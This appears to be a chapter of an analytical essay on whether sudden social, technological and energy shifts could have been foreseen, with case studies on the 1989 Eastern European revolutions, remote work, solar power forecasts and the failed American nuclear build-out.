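The average threshold is almost the same in the first two rows, yet turnout rises from 10% to 90%. In the third row, the second person is as bold as in the second row, but the third person is slightly more cautious, so the protest stalls at two people. One person's private change of mind, perhaps after a quarrel with a policeman, can therefore trigger a revolution, and it need not show up in any public trend. Before that change, an outside observer would see only one protester in an otherwise quiet country.

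Better polling would have helped only a little. Communist governments did commission opinion research, and Kuran notes that Czechoslovakia's official bulletin carried a warning to its researchers that the contents were "not even for your friends and acquaintances". Someone who read every issue might have known that many citizens were unhappy. To forecast the revolution, they would also have needed to know how many others had to protest before each unhappy citizen would join in, which the citizens may not have known themselves. *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!*, a simulation study of the same kind of process, finds that societies with low mobility systematically underestimate the potential for political change. East Germany, whose citizens could not travel freely, is a plausible example.

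In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann describes the Leipzig marches as publicly revealing hidden information about how bad the regime was. Her explanation differs slightly from Kuran's, in which East Germans already disliked the government and discovered that others did too. In Lohmann's, many of them were also learning about the government itself. The weekly turnout figures are consistent with both explanations.

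### An acceleration or a break?

The slow economic and demographic trends do not explain the timing of the collapse. A planner who extrapolated from a decade of weak growth and heavy debt would have forecast poorer communist governments rather than their disappearance. Mass demonstrations were unheard of in East Germany between 1953 and 1989, so until that August there was almost no earlier turnout from which to extrapolate. Under the definitions used for growth rates, turnout had a trend break in September 1989, followed by fast growth that gradually slowed.

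Poland is a better example of a visible trend that sped up. Solidarity was nearly nine years old when the elections were held, and the government had been making concessions faster since February 1989. Soviet policy had also moved in one direction since 1985, but nobody could tell from that where Gorbachev would stop. The Polish elections tested his limits. When a Solidarity government took office and Soviet troops did not intervene, people in neighbouring countries had new evidence about how much they risked by protesting.

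The best description of the 1989 collapses may be a set of slow, visible changes that crossed a threshold, as in the Berkeley cybersecurity planners' "New Normal" scenario. Someone watching for growth rates to rise would have had no warning from East Germany until about the third week of September, seven weeks before the Wall opened.

Five years was easily long enough for these governments to fall. A five-year plan written in January 1985, before Gorbachev came to power, would have ended in December 1989, when every Soviet-bloc country in Eastern Europe had new leaders and the border through Berlin was open. One written in January 1987 would have ended in December 1991, the month the Soviet Union dissolved. For estimating how often such changes happen, the six Eastern European countries are closer to one case than to six, because they were all under Soviet protection and people in each watched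 events in the others on television.

### Can a theory of surprise be tested?

Critics can fairly object that the threshold model can explain any outcome afterwards but can't predict one, because nobody can observe the thresholds beforehand. If people revolt, their thresholds must have been close together, and if they don't, there must have been a gap.

Kuran replied that his theory does make a prediction, which is that revolutions will keep surprising people. He stated this in the abstract of *Now out of Never* and made it the subject of *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995), written for a symposium in which Collins defended the opposite view. A series of revolutions that observers correctly predicted would count against the theory. The two disagreed less than it might seem, because Collins claimed to have foreseen a decline over decades, while Kuran denied that anyone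 could foresee when a revolution would happen.

The reply is sound but limited, because a prediction of surprise is easy to satisfy. Revolutions are rare, so even a well-informed forecaster will usually give one a low probability in any given year and look surprised when it comes, whether or not people hide their preferences. The 1989 paper also covers only unanticipated revolutions, so its cases cannot be used to estimate how often revolutions come as a surprise. Kuran chose them deliberately, comparing himself to a medical researcher who asks why seemingly healthy people die of heart attacks. *The Logic of Revolutions* (Kuran and Romero, 2019) makes the more cautious claim that revolutions are "typically" unforeseeable.

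Revolts may be hard to predict even when nobody hides their preferences. In her 1997 essay, Lohmann works through a game with ten people, in which a revolt succeeds if at least three join. Each person knows only their own cost of taking part. Three outcomes are consistent with everyone behaving sensibly: nobody joins, each person joins with a probability of about 4%, or each joins with a probability of about 28%. The people and the distribution of costs are the same in all three, and only people's expectations of one another differ. An observer with a perfect survey of grievances therefore could not know which outcome to expect.

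*Threshold Models Revised* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) offers a counterargument. It accepts that in the classic model, tiny differences in thresholds make the result highly unpredictable. But real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. When the model allowed for some randomness in individual behaviour, chance could start a protest that would otherwise never have begun. Outcomes then depended more on how strongly the group as a whole wanted change, which made them more predictable, especially in larger groups.

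Suppose that in Kuran's quiet society of ten, each of the two people with a threshold of 20% has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of protesting anyway on any given Monday. If either does, the opposition reaches 20%, the other one joins, and the protest spreads to nine people. The chance of that is just under 10% in any one week, so a forecaster asked about next Monday should say no. Over a year, the chance is more than 99%. On these assumptions, a planner can't predict the date of the revolution but can be almost certain that it will happen within five years, unless the police raise the thresholds first.

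## Remote work before and after the pandemic

*The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023) traces the share of full paid workdays that Americans spent at home from about 0.4% in 1965 to about 7% in 2019, doubling every 13 years on average. Extending that rate from 2019 gives about 9% for 2024, but the actual figure was nearly 28%. Forecasters of remote work had half a century of data, whereas forecasters of the East German protests had almost no earlier turnout to go on. The remote work data was enough to predict the direction of the change but not its timing, because a virus caused the jump.

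The table averages the monthly figures in *Work from Home Rate* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026). The last row comes from *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

| Period | Share of full paid workdays at home |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.2% |
| May 2020 (highest month) | 61.6% |
| May–December 2020 | 47.7% |
| 2021 | 33.6% |
| 2022 | 30.4% |
| 2023 | 28.8% |
| 2024 | 27.6% |
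| 2025 | 27.1% |
| January–March 2026 | 25.4% |
| July 2026 | about 26% |

The 61.6% peak is a little misleading because it covers only people who were working. In May 2020, 40% of respondents were working from home, 26% were at their workplace and 34% were not working. The share working from home rose partly because people whose jobs could not be done remotely dropped out of the count. The survey also began only in late May, and the share may have been higher in April.

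Barrero and colleagues estimate that the lasting rise in remote work equals almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic pace. That figure depends heavily on how the pace is measured, but each method below gives a period far longer than a five-year plan. If the remote share grew by its 1965–2019 average of about an eighth of a percentage point a year, it would take roughly 150 years to climb from 7% to 26%. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, it would take about 24 years. The 40-year figure implies a gain of nearly half a point a year, which is reasonable only if the share was rising much faster just before 2020 than it had on average since 1965.

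Remote work jumped, fell by more than half from its peak and has drifted down since, so it did not accelerate in the strict sense. Barrero and colleagues call the recent pattern stable, which is fair compared with 2020, but the yearly average still fell by 3.3 points between 2022 and 2025. At that rate, it would take about 18 more years to return to its 2019 level. If the pandemic mostly brought forward growth that was coming anyway, we would expect some kind of pause, since the old trend would take decades to reach the current level.

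### How the survey counts a day at home

The figures from 2020 onwards come from the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, which the economists run online about once a month. It covers US residents aged 20 to 64 who earned at least $10,000 in an earlier year. For each day of the previous week, respondents report whether they worked six hours or more, and where. The economists discard people who rush through the questionnaire and, for some results, those who fail attention checks, such as being told to answer "purple" when asked the colour of grass. They then weight the answers by age, sex, education and earnings to match the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly labour survey.

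The day-by-day question dates only from November 2021, and the researchers adjust the earlier data to fit it, which affects the estimates. In April 2021, *Why Working from Home Will Stick* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2021) put the share for March 2021 at about 45%, while the current series puts it at 34.8%.

The 2019 figure comes from a different source, the American Time Use Survey, in which government interviewers phone people and ask them to describe a single day. The think tank AEI questions joining older federal estimates to the new survey, since the change of method could account for some of the jump. One check is to use the Time Use Survey for both years. Buckman, Barrero and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Work from Home*, applied the same six-hour rule to its 2023 data and got 19.8%. This supports AEI's concern about the size of the rise, but the share still nearly tripled from 2019,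 compared with a quadrupling in the spliced series.

Other official figures differ much more. Ozimek and Carlson report that in August 2023, 19.5% of workers in the Current Population Survey had worked at home at some point in the week, against 45.9% in the economists' data. Counting only full-time workers raised the official figure to just 20.7%. For 2023 as a whole, 14% of working hours in the Current Population Survey were worked at home, according to *How Much Work from Home Is There in the United States?* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2024).

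Buckman and colleagues suspected that the official question led people to leave out ordinary remote work, because it opened with a reference to the pandemic and asked about work at home "for pay". They gave the official version to a quarter of their respondents and a reworded one to another quarter. The new wording raised the reported share of hours worked at home by 3 percentage points, or about 15%, so wording explains part of the gap but not most of it. The American Community Survey asks how people usually get to work, so it mainly counts those who never commute. It put their share at 13.9% in 2023, not far from the 16.9% in the economists' survey.

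After Buckman and colleagues matched ages, earnings and definitions as closely as they could, estimates of the remote-work share for 2024 ranged from 18% to 28%. The economists' survey and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey are near the top of that range. An online survey may attract people who are comfortable working online. The safest estimate is probably that the share has settled between a fifth and slightly over a quarter.

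Whether that is structural change depends on the job. Over the year to August 2026, 62% of full-time employees still went to their workplace every day, 26% split the week and 12% worked only at home. About half of those with a degree worked from home at least one day a week. Office work has changed in a lasting way, but most shops, factories and restaurants operate as they did before.

### Why people did not go back

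The technology for remote work was in place for some time before the pandemic. In 2000, hardly any American adults had broadband at home, and Zoom, Dropbox and Slack did not exist. By 2018, all three were available and more than 70% of adults had home broadband. It is puzzling that so few people worked full days from home before 2020, and that so many still did after the danger from the pandemic had passed.

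The best-supported explanation is that employers and workers had expected working from home to go badly, and learned otherwise when they had no choice. In the 2021 paper, nearly six in ten of those who had worked from home said they were more productive there than they had expected, while 14% said they were less productive than expected. On average, productivity at home exceeded expectations by 7.1%. According to workers, employers planned 1.5 more days a week at home for those who reported the best surprises than for those who reported the worst. These findings rely on people's own judgement of their productivity and their memory of what they had expected, and people who enjoy skipping the commute have a motive to overrate their productivity at home. In a revised version of the paper, Barrero and colleagues estimate that forced experimentation accounts for over 90% of the lasting rise in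 working from home. Their estimate comes from a model built around the same survey, so it has the same weaknesses.

The average person who worked from home had also spent 15 hours learning and setting up, and had acquired $561 of equipment, most of which employers paid for. With the hours valued at each worker's wage, the time and equipment together came to about 0.7% of a year's GDP. Firms bought systems of their own too, and business investment in computers and software rose from 3.8% to 4.2% of GDP during 2020, while other business investment fell.

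The stigma around remote work also fell. Before the pandemic, many managers saw working from home as shirking. Two-thirds of respondents said that opinions of remote work had improved among people they knew, and less than 7% said that opinions had worsened. Fear of infection also kept some people at home. Only 28% of respondents expected to return completely to their old activities once a vaccine was widely available.

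Coordination among firms is the hardest of these explanations to test. In the economists' model, remote work benefits each firm more when more of the others use it. A law firm, for example, can work remotely more easily if its clients do. The model resembles Kuran's threshold model of protest. If the effect is strong enough, an economy can settle into either office work or partly remote work, and a shock that moves everyone at once can shift it from one to the other. The argument is plausible, but the paper models the effect without measuring it.

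### Surges that faded

Australia's lockdowns were close to a natural experiment. After a national lockdown in early 2020, some states had long further lockdowns and others had few, mainly because of where outbreaks happened. *A new equilibrium* (Ketter, Morris and Yu, 2025) followed more than 10,000 office workers from 2002 to 2023. Until 2019, working from home followed almost the same path in both groups of states. The table shows how much higher the share of hours worked at home then rose in the three places with long lockdowns than in the rest of the country.

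| | Extra days of lockdown | Extra share of hours at home, 2020–21 | Extra share, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Capital Territory | 46 | 11.2 points | no lasting effect |
| New South Wales | 90 | 24.1 points | 8.9 points |
| Victoria | 206 | 34.9 points | 12.3 points |

The surge in remote work in the Capital Territory, which contains Canberra, was temporary. The gap rose from zero to 11 points, then returned to zero. In the two states, a little over a third of the extra remote work lasted. Three places are too few to say how long a shock must last to have a permanent effect, but the pattern fits the idea that people need time to learn how to work remotely, buy what they need and make new arrangements. In the states with long lockdowns, office vacancy rates in city centres more than tripled after 2019, and office workers who moved house went further from the centre. Elsewhere,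 vacancy rates held steady or fell.

Working at home all week also mostly faded, even where occasional remote work lasted. Long lockdowns made Australian office workers much more likely to do at least some work at home, and 49% of that effect remained in 2022–23, compared with only 11% of the effect on working entirely at home. The United States had a similar pattern on a larger scale. The share of days worked at home rose by 54 percentage points, and about 19 points of that increase remained.

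This contrast weakens the sunk-cost explanation, because someone who had bought a desk and learned to run a video meeting could have worked from home five days a week as easily as two. Hybrid work suited both workers and employers once they had tried it, but fully remote work suited fewer employers. American workers valued the option of two or three days at home at about 7% of their pay. Most managers were content with one or two days at home but wanted staff on site for the rest of the week to support company culture and new ideas.

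A surge is therefore likely to last if the shock has lasting effects, such as new knowledge, new equipment or a change in what others are doing, and if decision-makers still prefer the new arrangement once they are free to drop it. If people switched only because the alternative was temporarily banned, the surge will end when the ban is lifted.

### What was knowable in mid-2020

Extrapolating the early decline in remote work would have misled forecasters. The share of days worked from home fell from 61.6% in May 2020 to 51.2% in July. A straight line through those two figures reaches the 2019 level in April 2021, when the actual share was 35%. Executives' opinions also offered little guidance, because they conflicted. Netflix's chief executive said he saw no positives in remote work, while the head of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid said her company had adapted "unbelievably well".

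Asking many firms about their plans produced much better forecasts. The Atlanta Fed's *Firms expect working from home to triple* (2020) reported that firms surveyed that May expected 16.6% of workdays to be at home after the pandemic, up from 5.5% in 2019. In November 2024, firms in the same survey reported 20%. Economists also asked workers about their employers' plans from July 2020 to March 2021. The workers' answers averaged 21.3%, and the actual share in 2024 was 27.6%. Both forecasts were about a fifth too low, but they were far closer than predicting either a return to the 2019 level or a continuation of the lockdown level.

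In this case, people could roughly tell a lasting change from a temporary one within three months of the first lockdowns. That doesn't mean such surveys always work. In September 2020, the Atlanta Fed (2020) reported that firms also expected to cut travel spending by nearly 30% and to hold about half of their outside meetings online, up from less than a fifth. A fair test of the surveys would score those predictions too. Firms also have more control over where their staff work than over most things a planner needs to forecast.

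None of this would have helped someone writing a five-year plan in 2019, because nothing in the trend in remote work pointed to a pandemic. But a planner could have seen that far more work could be done from home than was being done there. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that nearly 40% of American jobs could be done from home, about five times the share of days that people actually worked there before the pandemic. The gap couldn't be used to predict when remote work would increase, but it meant that a large increase would need no new technology once something forced people to stay home.

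## Solar power and the forecasts that missed it

Past trends gave no sign of the pandemic that sent office workers home in 2020. Forecasters have less excuse for underestimating solar power, which grew for twenty years without any comparable shock. The figures were public, yet the best-known energy projections missed most of the growth.

The table gives rounded global figures. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the capacity of one large nuclear reactor. Solar panels produce on average only about an eighth of their rated capacity because of night, cloud and low sun.

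| Year | Capacity at year's end | Added that year | Doubling time of capacity over the previous five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5 GW | 1.5 GW | – |
| 2010 | 40 GW | 17 GW | 1.7 years |
| 2015 | 230 GW | 50 GW | 2.0 years |
| 2020 | 770 GW | 140 GW | 2.9 years |
| 2025 | 2,800 GW | 605–690 GW | 2.7 years |

Estimates for the last row differ. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, first put additions in 2025 at 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). It put the total at about 2.8 terawatts (TW, thousands of gigawatts), according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026). By November 2026 the agency was using 634 GW for additions. The trade association SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW. *Trends in PV Applications 2026* (2026), from IEA PVPS,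 a research programme linked to the agency, gives about 690 GW added and a total of 2.96 TW. The International Renewable Energy Agency has the lowest total, 2.393 TW, according to Kizhakedath's *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (2026).

Some of the spread comes from units. Panels produce direct current and grids carry alternating current, and the equipment that converts one into the other is often rated lower than the panels. De l'Epine (2026), who manages the research programme's market analysis, complained that the two kinds of number "continue to confuse market statistics". Still, the highest count of additions is only 14% above the lowest, a small gap compared with the forecast errors below.

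Solar mostly did not accelerate in the strict sense. Its doubling time lengthened until 2020 and then shortened slightly. The clearest speed-up came in 2023, when annual additions rose by 85%. So for most of these twenty years, a forecaster only had to foresee that growth would continue, not that the trend would break.

### Flat lines from a rising start

Every year the IEA publishes a *World Energy Outlook*, with scenarios that run for decades. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra has for years plotted the solar projections in successive editions against what happened. In his chart, as Koomey describes it in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, each edition's line starts from recent annual installations and then stays roughly level. By the next edition installations have risen, so the new line starts higher and again stays level. In effect, the agency repeatedly forecast no change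 in annual additions. The pattern is well enough known that a new book explores it (Hannam 2026, *Chart of the Day*).

The 2017 and 2018 editions are fairly recent, but enough time has passed to test them. Koomey examined both and described annual installations as staying "in the 100 GW range" for two decades under the agency's central scenario. The outcomes come from SolarPower Europe's counts in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026), which imply additions of 452 GW in 2023 and about 244 GW in 2022. For comparison, the third column assumes that additions would grow by the same factor over the next five years as they had over the previous five. Additions were about 100 GW in both 2017 and 2018, up from roughly 30 GW in 2012 and 38 GW in 2013.

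| Edition and year tested | Agency's central scenario | Past growth extrapolated | Actual additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, for 2022 | about 100 GW (59% too low) | about 330 GW (35% too high) | 244 GW |
| 2018, for 2023 | about 100 GW (78% too low) | about 260 GW (42% too low) | 452 GW |

SolarPower Europe tends to report slightly higher figures than the agency, but taking 5 or 10% off the last column would change little. Extrapolation missed by more than a third both times, once too high and once too low. The agency's projections missed by more, and both were too low.

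In a column for pv magazine, Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland describe a review covering a much longer period. The university's researchers examined every outlook published from 1993 to 2022 and found that the agency had largely underestimated wind and especially solar, but had projected total energy demand well.

That second result is less impressive than it seems, because total energy demand changes slowly. It grew by about 1.4% a year worldwide over the past decade, according to IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. At that rate, a forecaster who assumed no growth would be only about 7% too low after five years. A forecaster can therefore be right about total demand and still be very wrong about how the mix of sources is changing, and a planner who checked only the agency's record on total demand would have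 trusted its solar figures far too much.

### Is a scenario a forecast?

The IEA's standing defence is that its scenarios show where a given set of policies would lead, and are not forecasts. They let governments see what would happen if they did nothing more. The scenario in the table, then called New Policies, assumed that current policies would continue and that governments would renew them when they expired. If governments later did more, the outcome would differ from the scenario without proving it wrong. Governments did do more; for instance, China announced a carbon-neutrality target in 2020, and the United States passed large clean-energy subsidies in 2022.

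This is a fair description of what the scenarios are, but I don't think it can carry the weight of the error.

 

The first difficulty, as Koomey points out, is that growth stopped in the first year of every projection. It should have continued if policy alone had driven the previous decade's growth and the scenario kept that policy in place.

The agency's more ambitious scenarios were also too low. In both editions, the scenario with stronger climate policy had about twice the annual installations of the central scenario by 2040, or very roughly 200 GW. The world passed that in 2022. Lopez and his colleagues note that annual additions in the agency's 2022 net-zero scenario peak at 657 GW, in 2040. SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW in 2025, though the agency's own figure is slightly below the peak. A net-zero scenario works backwards from a target and may need no more solar than that. But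 the scenarios with strong policies fell behind too, which suggests that weak policy assumptions were not the whole problem.

General pessimism about clean technology cannot explain the pattern either, since energy forecasters overrated green hydrogen. Koomey suggests that the agency's model may have contained arbitrary limits on how much wind and solar a grid could absorb, like the limits on wind power that he and his colleagues had found in the US government's energy model. This does not explain why such limits would constrain the forecasts from the first year.

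### The loop between cost and demand

Flat additions were implausible mainly because of what they would have done to costs. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making something falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. As a formula, this learning curve is

cost = C₀ · (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

where Q is everything produced so far and C₀ is the cost when that total was Q₀. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Koomey puts the fall for solar at 20–25% per doubling, which makes b about 0.32 to 0.42.

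World capacity was about 500 GW at the end of 2018. Twenty more years at 100 GW a year would have brought it to 2,500 GW, or 2.3 doublings, and cut costs by 40–49%. The scenario therefore implied that panels would get much cheaper over two decades while annual installations stayed flat.

In practice, cheaper panels attracted more buyers, whose orders made panels cheaper still. Ordinary customers couldn't start this cycle because early panels were far too expensive, at $256 per watt of capacity in 1956. The first practical use was on a satellite, where almost any price was worth paying. Governments later created a larger market by guaranteeing solar producers a fixed price for their electricity, as Germany did from 2000. The agency was right that policy mattered, but the same policy led to much more solar once costs had fallen far enough.

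Costs have since fallen faster than Koomey's range implies. Kizhakedath reports that installation costs dropped 88% between 2010 and 2025. Capacity doubled about six times in that period, so costs fell by nearly 30% per doubling. But low prices increase production as well as result from it, so the curve alone can't show how much of the fall came from experience in making panels.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast cost?

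Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took a simpler approach that ignores production and uses only past costs. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, negative if costs are falling, and n is that year's random shock. In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a shock affects every later year, whereas in an ordinary trend line costs return to the line after a bad year.

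To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the latest value and adds τ times the average past change. If that average comes from m yearly changes, the expected squared error, measured against the size of the technology's own yearly shocks, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the bracket comes from the accumulation of future shocks, and would be there even if the forecaster knew the true drift. The τ²/m comes from estimating the drift wrongly, which adds an error that grows with each year forecast but shrinks with more data. With only five past changes as data, the typical error is nearly three times as large at five years as at one.

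Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polystyrene. They made 6,391 forecasts from successive past years, looking up to twenty years ahead and using only the data available at the time. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as in its simplest version. The formula matched the errors once they let part of each year's shock carry over into the next. They chose the strength of that carry-over to fit the errors, so the good match is partly built in, although they had to use the same value for all twenty horizons. Some trends broke, but not often or sharply enough to make the forecasts useless.

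The test makes the method look better than it is, because it leaves out technologies that a forecaster at the start of the data series would not have known to drop. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including nuclear power, whose costs rose.

For solar they used 33 yearly changes, an average fall of about 10% a year and a price of $0.82 a watt in 2013. Putting these into their formula for five years ahead gives:

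- a middle forecast of about $0.50 a watt in 2018
- a 95% range from $0.19 to $1.28
- roughly a one-in-seven chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2018 than in 2013.

The top of that range is more than six times the bottom. Even a steady trend can lead to very different outcomes within five years, and a planner who used only the middle figure would miss that. The method also doesn't predict how many panels people will buy, which is what the agency got wrong. But the expected fall in price would have given forecasters a good reason to doubt that demand would stay flat.

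### The slowdown of 2026

Annual solar additions grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. The IEA expects them to fall by 14% in 2026, to 547 GW, which would be the first decline in over a decade (Øvrebø, 2026, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, "China slowdown brings a fall in new solar"). SolarPower Europe expected a smaller fall of 8%, to 612 GW, according to pv Europe.

Most of the decline comes from China, which installed more than half of the world's new solar in 2025. In the middle of that year, China stopped guaranteeing fixed prices and made developers compete in auctions. Developers rushed to finish projects before the change, and installations slowed afterwards. The research firm BloombergNEF expects China to install 243 GW in 2026, 37% less than in 2025, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026).

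A second cause, which may last longer, is that panels in the same region all produce the most power around midday, so each new one adds power when there is already plenty. Midday prices drop, and grid operators order some plants to switch off, which is known as curtailment. BloombergNEF thinks several large markets are reaching saturation. This is how an S-curve might start to level off. But batteries can move midday power to the evening, and the world added about 110 GW of them in 2025.

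The IEA had already become more cautious before the fall. In October 2025 it cut its forecast of renewable growth for 2025–2030 by 5%, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*. It cut its solar forecast by 129 GW for China and 140 GW for the United States, and raised its figures for India, the Middle East and the EU. The revised forecast was about 3.6 TW of new solar over the six years, with additions approaching 700 GW in 2030. A year later the agency again forecast 3.6 TW, this time for 2026–2031, according to Touriño Jacobo's *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (2026). It now expects 632 GW in 2030, almost the same as it counted for 2025.

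The agency is again projecting that annual additions will stay flat at about the latest figure. These numbers come from its medium-term report, which it calls a forecast, so if they are wrong it cannot defend them as scenarios. There is better reason to believe this projection than there was in 2018, because additions are falling and BloombergNEF, working separately, expects only 658 GW in 2030. Doubling the agency's figure, as Hoekstra's chart might suggest, would give more than 1,200 GW.

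Some recent forecasts have been too high. In August 2026, BloombergNEF still expected 649 GW for the year, but by the end of November it had cut its forecast by 14%, to 556 GW. Lopez and his colleagues wrote that the market could reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030, which now looks optimistic. De l'Epine thinks it can't reach that level until markets in Africa and Latin America develop.

If annual additions stayed flat, solar capacity would still grow substantially. Adding 547 GW to 2.8 TW is growth of about 20% in a year. But the feedback loop that drove the growth would slow. At 600 GW a year, the next doubling of capacity would take 4.7 years rather than 2.7, and on Koomey's learning rates, costs would fall by about 5–6% a year rather than 8–10%.

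### Has the power system changed?

Solar generated about 2,800 terawatt-hours in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2022 and just over 8% of the world's electricity. It supplied a much smaller share of all energy, roughly 1.5%, inferred from the IEA's finding that the 600 terawatt-hours solar added that year met over a quarter of the 1.3% growth in energy demand. This share somewhat understates solar's usefulness, because total energy includes the heat that engines and fossil-fuel power stations waste.

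Solar has grown fast for twenty years, but it has not structurally changed what supplies most of the world's electricity. A planner who ignored solar in 2020 would have missed capacity more than tripling by 2025, but would have been right that other sources would still produce over nine-tenths of the world's electricity. If solar keeps adding 600 terawatt-hours a year and electricity demand keeps growing at 3%, solar's share will be about 15% in 2030. How long energy transitions usually take is disputed, but this one will not be complete within the next five years.

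The mix of new electricity supply has changed much more than the mix of total supply, so companies that build coal plants already face a structural change. Solar's extra output in 2025 equalled about three-fifths of the growth in electricity demand, and coal-fired generation fell. Wind and solar together rose from 1% of electricity in 2005 to 4% in 2015 and 15% in 2024, according to Evans (2025), in *IEA: Renewables will be world's top power source 'by 2026'*. The IEA expected all renewables, including hydropower, to overtake coal by 2026 at the latest.

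It has also come sooner in some countries than in the world as a whole. De l'Epine estimates that in 2026 solar will supply more than 15% of electricity demand in 17 countries, and more than 20% in probably more than ten. In Pakistan, households and businesses installed nearly all of the roughly 10 GW added in 2025, on rooftops and other small sites. Grid companies there have to plan for customers who buy much less electricity from them at midday but may still want full supply after dark.

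## Accelerations that were expected and did not come

Energy forecasters underrated solar power because they would not extrapolate a fast trend. Other forecasters, just as well informed, were badly wrong because they extrapolated fast trends in American nuclear power, internet traffic in the late 1990s and self-driving cars. People committed money on the assumption that these trends would continue.

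### A thousand reactors by 2000

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, forecast that the United States would have between 825 and 1,500 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, or very roughly a thousand large reactors. Gielecki and Hewlett, in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, put actual capacity in 1994 at 99 GW, less than an eighth of the low end of the forecast, and no utility had ordered a new plant since 1978.

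The forecast followed a real boom. The magazine Resources reported that utilities announced plans for more than 17 GW of nuclear plants in the first nine months of 1966, three times as much as in all of 1965. It also reported that the commission kept raising its long-range projection as orders surged through 1967. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, recalled that planners in industrial countries also firmly believed electricity use would keep growing by 7–8% a year for the rest of the century, with stable energy prices. At 7% a year, Americans would have used 6.6 times as much electricity in 2000 as in 1972, enough demand to accommodate a great many reactors.

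The table gives orders and cancellations from the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study by the US government's energy statistics office.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
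| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

Nuclear power ran into trouble before reactor orders peaked, but utilities kept ordering. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) describes a July 1971 court ruling that made the Atomic Energy Commission assess all the environmental hazards of a plant, not just radiation. The ruling helped to create a backlog of licence applications and raised costs. In the same year, the commission learned that emergency cooling systems might not work as designed, and hearings on new rules dragged on for a year and a half.

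The Arab oil embargo of October 1973 made oil expensive, which should have helped nuclear power. A federal plan of November 1974 called for nuclear power to supply more than half of the country's electricity by the twenty-first century. But the embargo also raised electricity prices and slowed the economy, so demand for electricity grew much less than utilities had expected. Orders for nuclear plants fell by a third in 1974 and almost stopped in 1975.

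The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania happened in March 1979. By then utilities had placed only 13 orders in four years and cancelled 52 of the 100 reactors in the table. The accident therefore cannot have ended the trend, though it made recovery less likely. Regulators stopped issuing operating licences for ten months and tightened their rules, which probably contributed to some later cancellations.

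In the study, utilities' stated reasons for cancelling included lower demand forecasts for 52 reactors, a shortage of finance for 44, regulation for 38 and the loss of a cost advantage for 18. Most cancellations had more than one reason. The Energy Information Administration warned that a stated reason is not necessarily the true one, but independent evidence supports lower demand forecasts as a reason. In 1972, regional electricity councils expected peak demand to grow by 7.7–9.9% a year. By 1981 they expected 1.8–4.2%.

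Weak demand can't fully explain the nuclear cancellations, because over the same period utilities cancelled 110 GW of nuclear plants but only 23 GW of fossil-fuel plants. Nuclear plants cost more and took longer to build, so a utility that ordered one had to forecast demand further ahead and borrow more money while it waited.

### What the nuclear forecasters could have checked

By 1967, utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 MW when the largest plant in operation produced 255 MW. Holl and colleagues conclude that most of these designs relied on assumptions and extrapolations about safety and reliability instead of operating experience. A forecaster in 1967 could have known that nobody had run a plant of the size expected to dominate the industry.

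The 1972 forecast was more defensible when compared with utilities' orders. The country had about 30 GW licensed for operation at the end of 1974, so reaching the forecast's low end of 825 GW by 2000 meant adding 31 GW a year. That was possible if the ordering boom lasted, since utilities had ordered an average of 40 GW a year from 1972 to 1974. The high end required 57 GW a year, more than utilities had ever ordered in a single year.

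Later forecasters had less excuse for overestimating nuclear capacity. The commission's next forecast had a low case of 850 GW by 2000, which its successor agency cut to 625 GW in 1975, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. At the end of that year, reactors in operation or on order totaled 207 GW, and utilities were cancelling three reactors for every one they ordered. Just before Three Mile Island, the government's expectations still implied 340 GW by 2000, according to GAO, although the total in operation or on order had fallen to 192 GW and was still falling. Officials were in effect counting on about 150 GW of new orders, when utilities had placed only six orders in two years.

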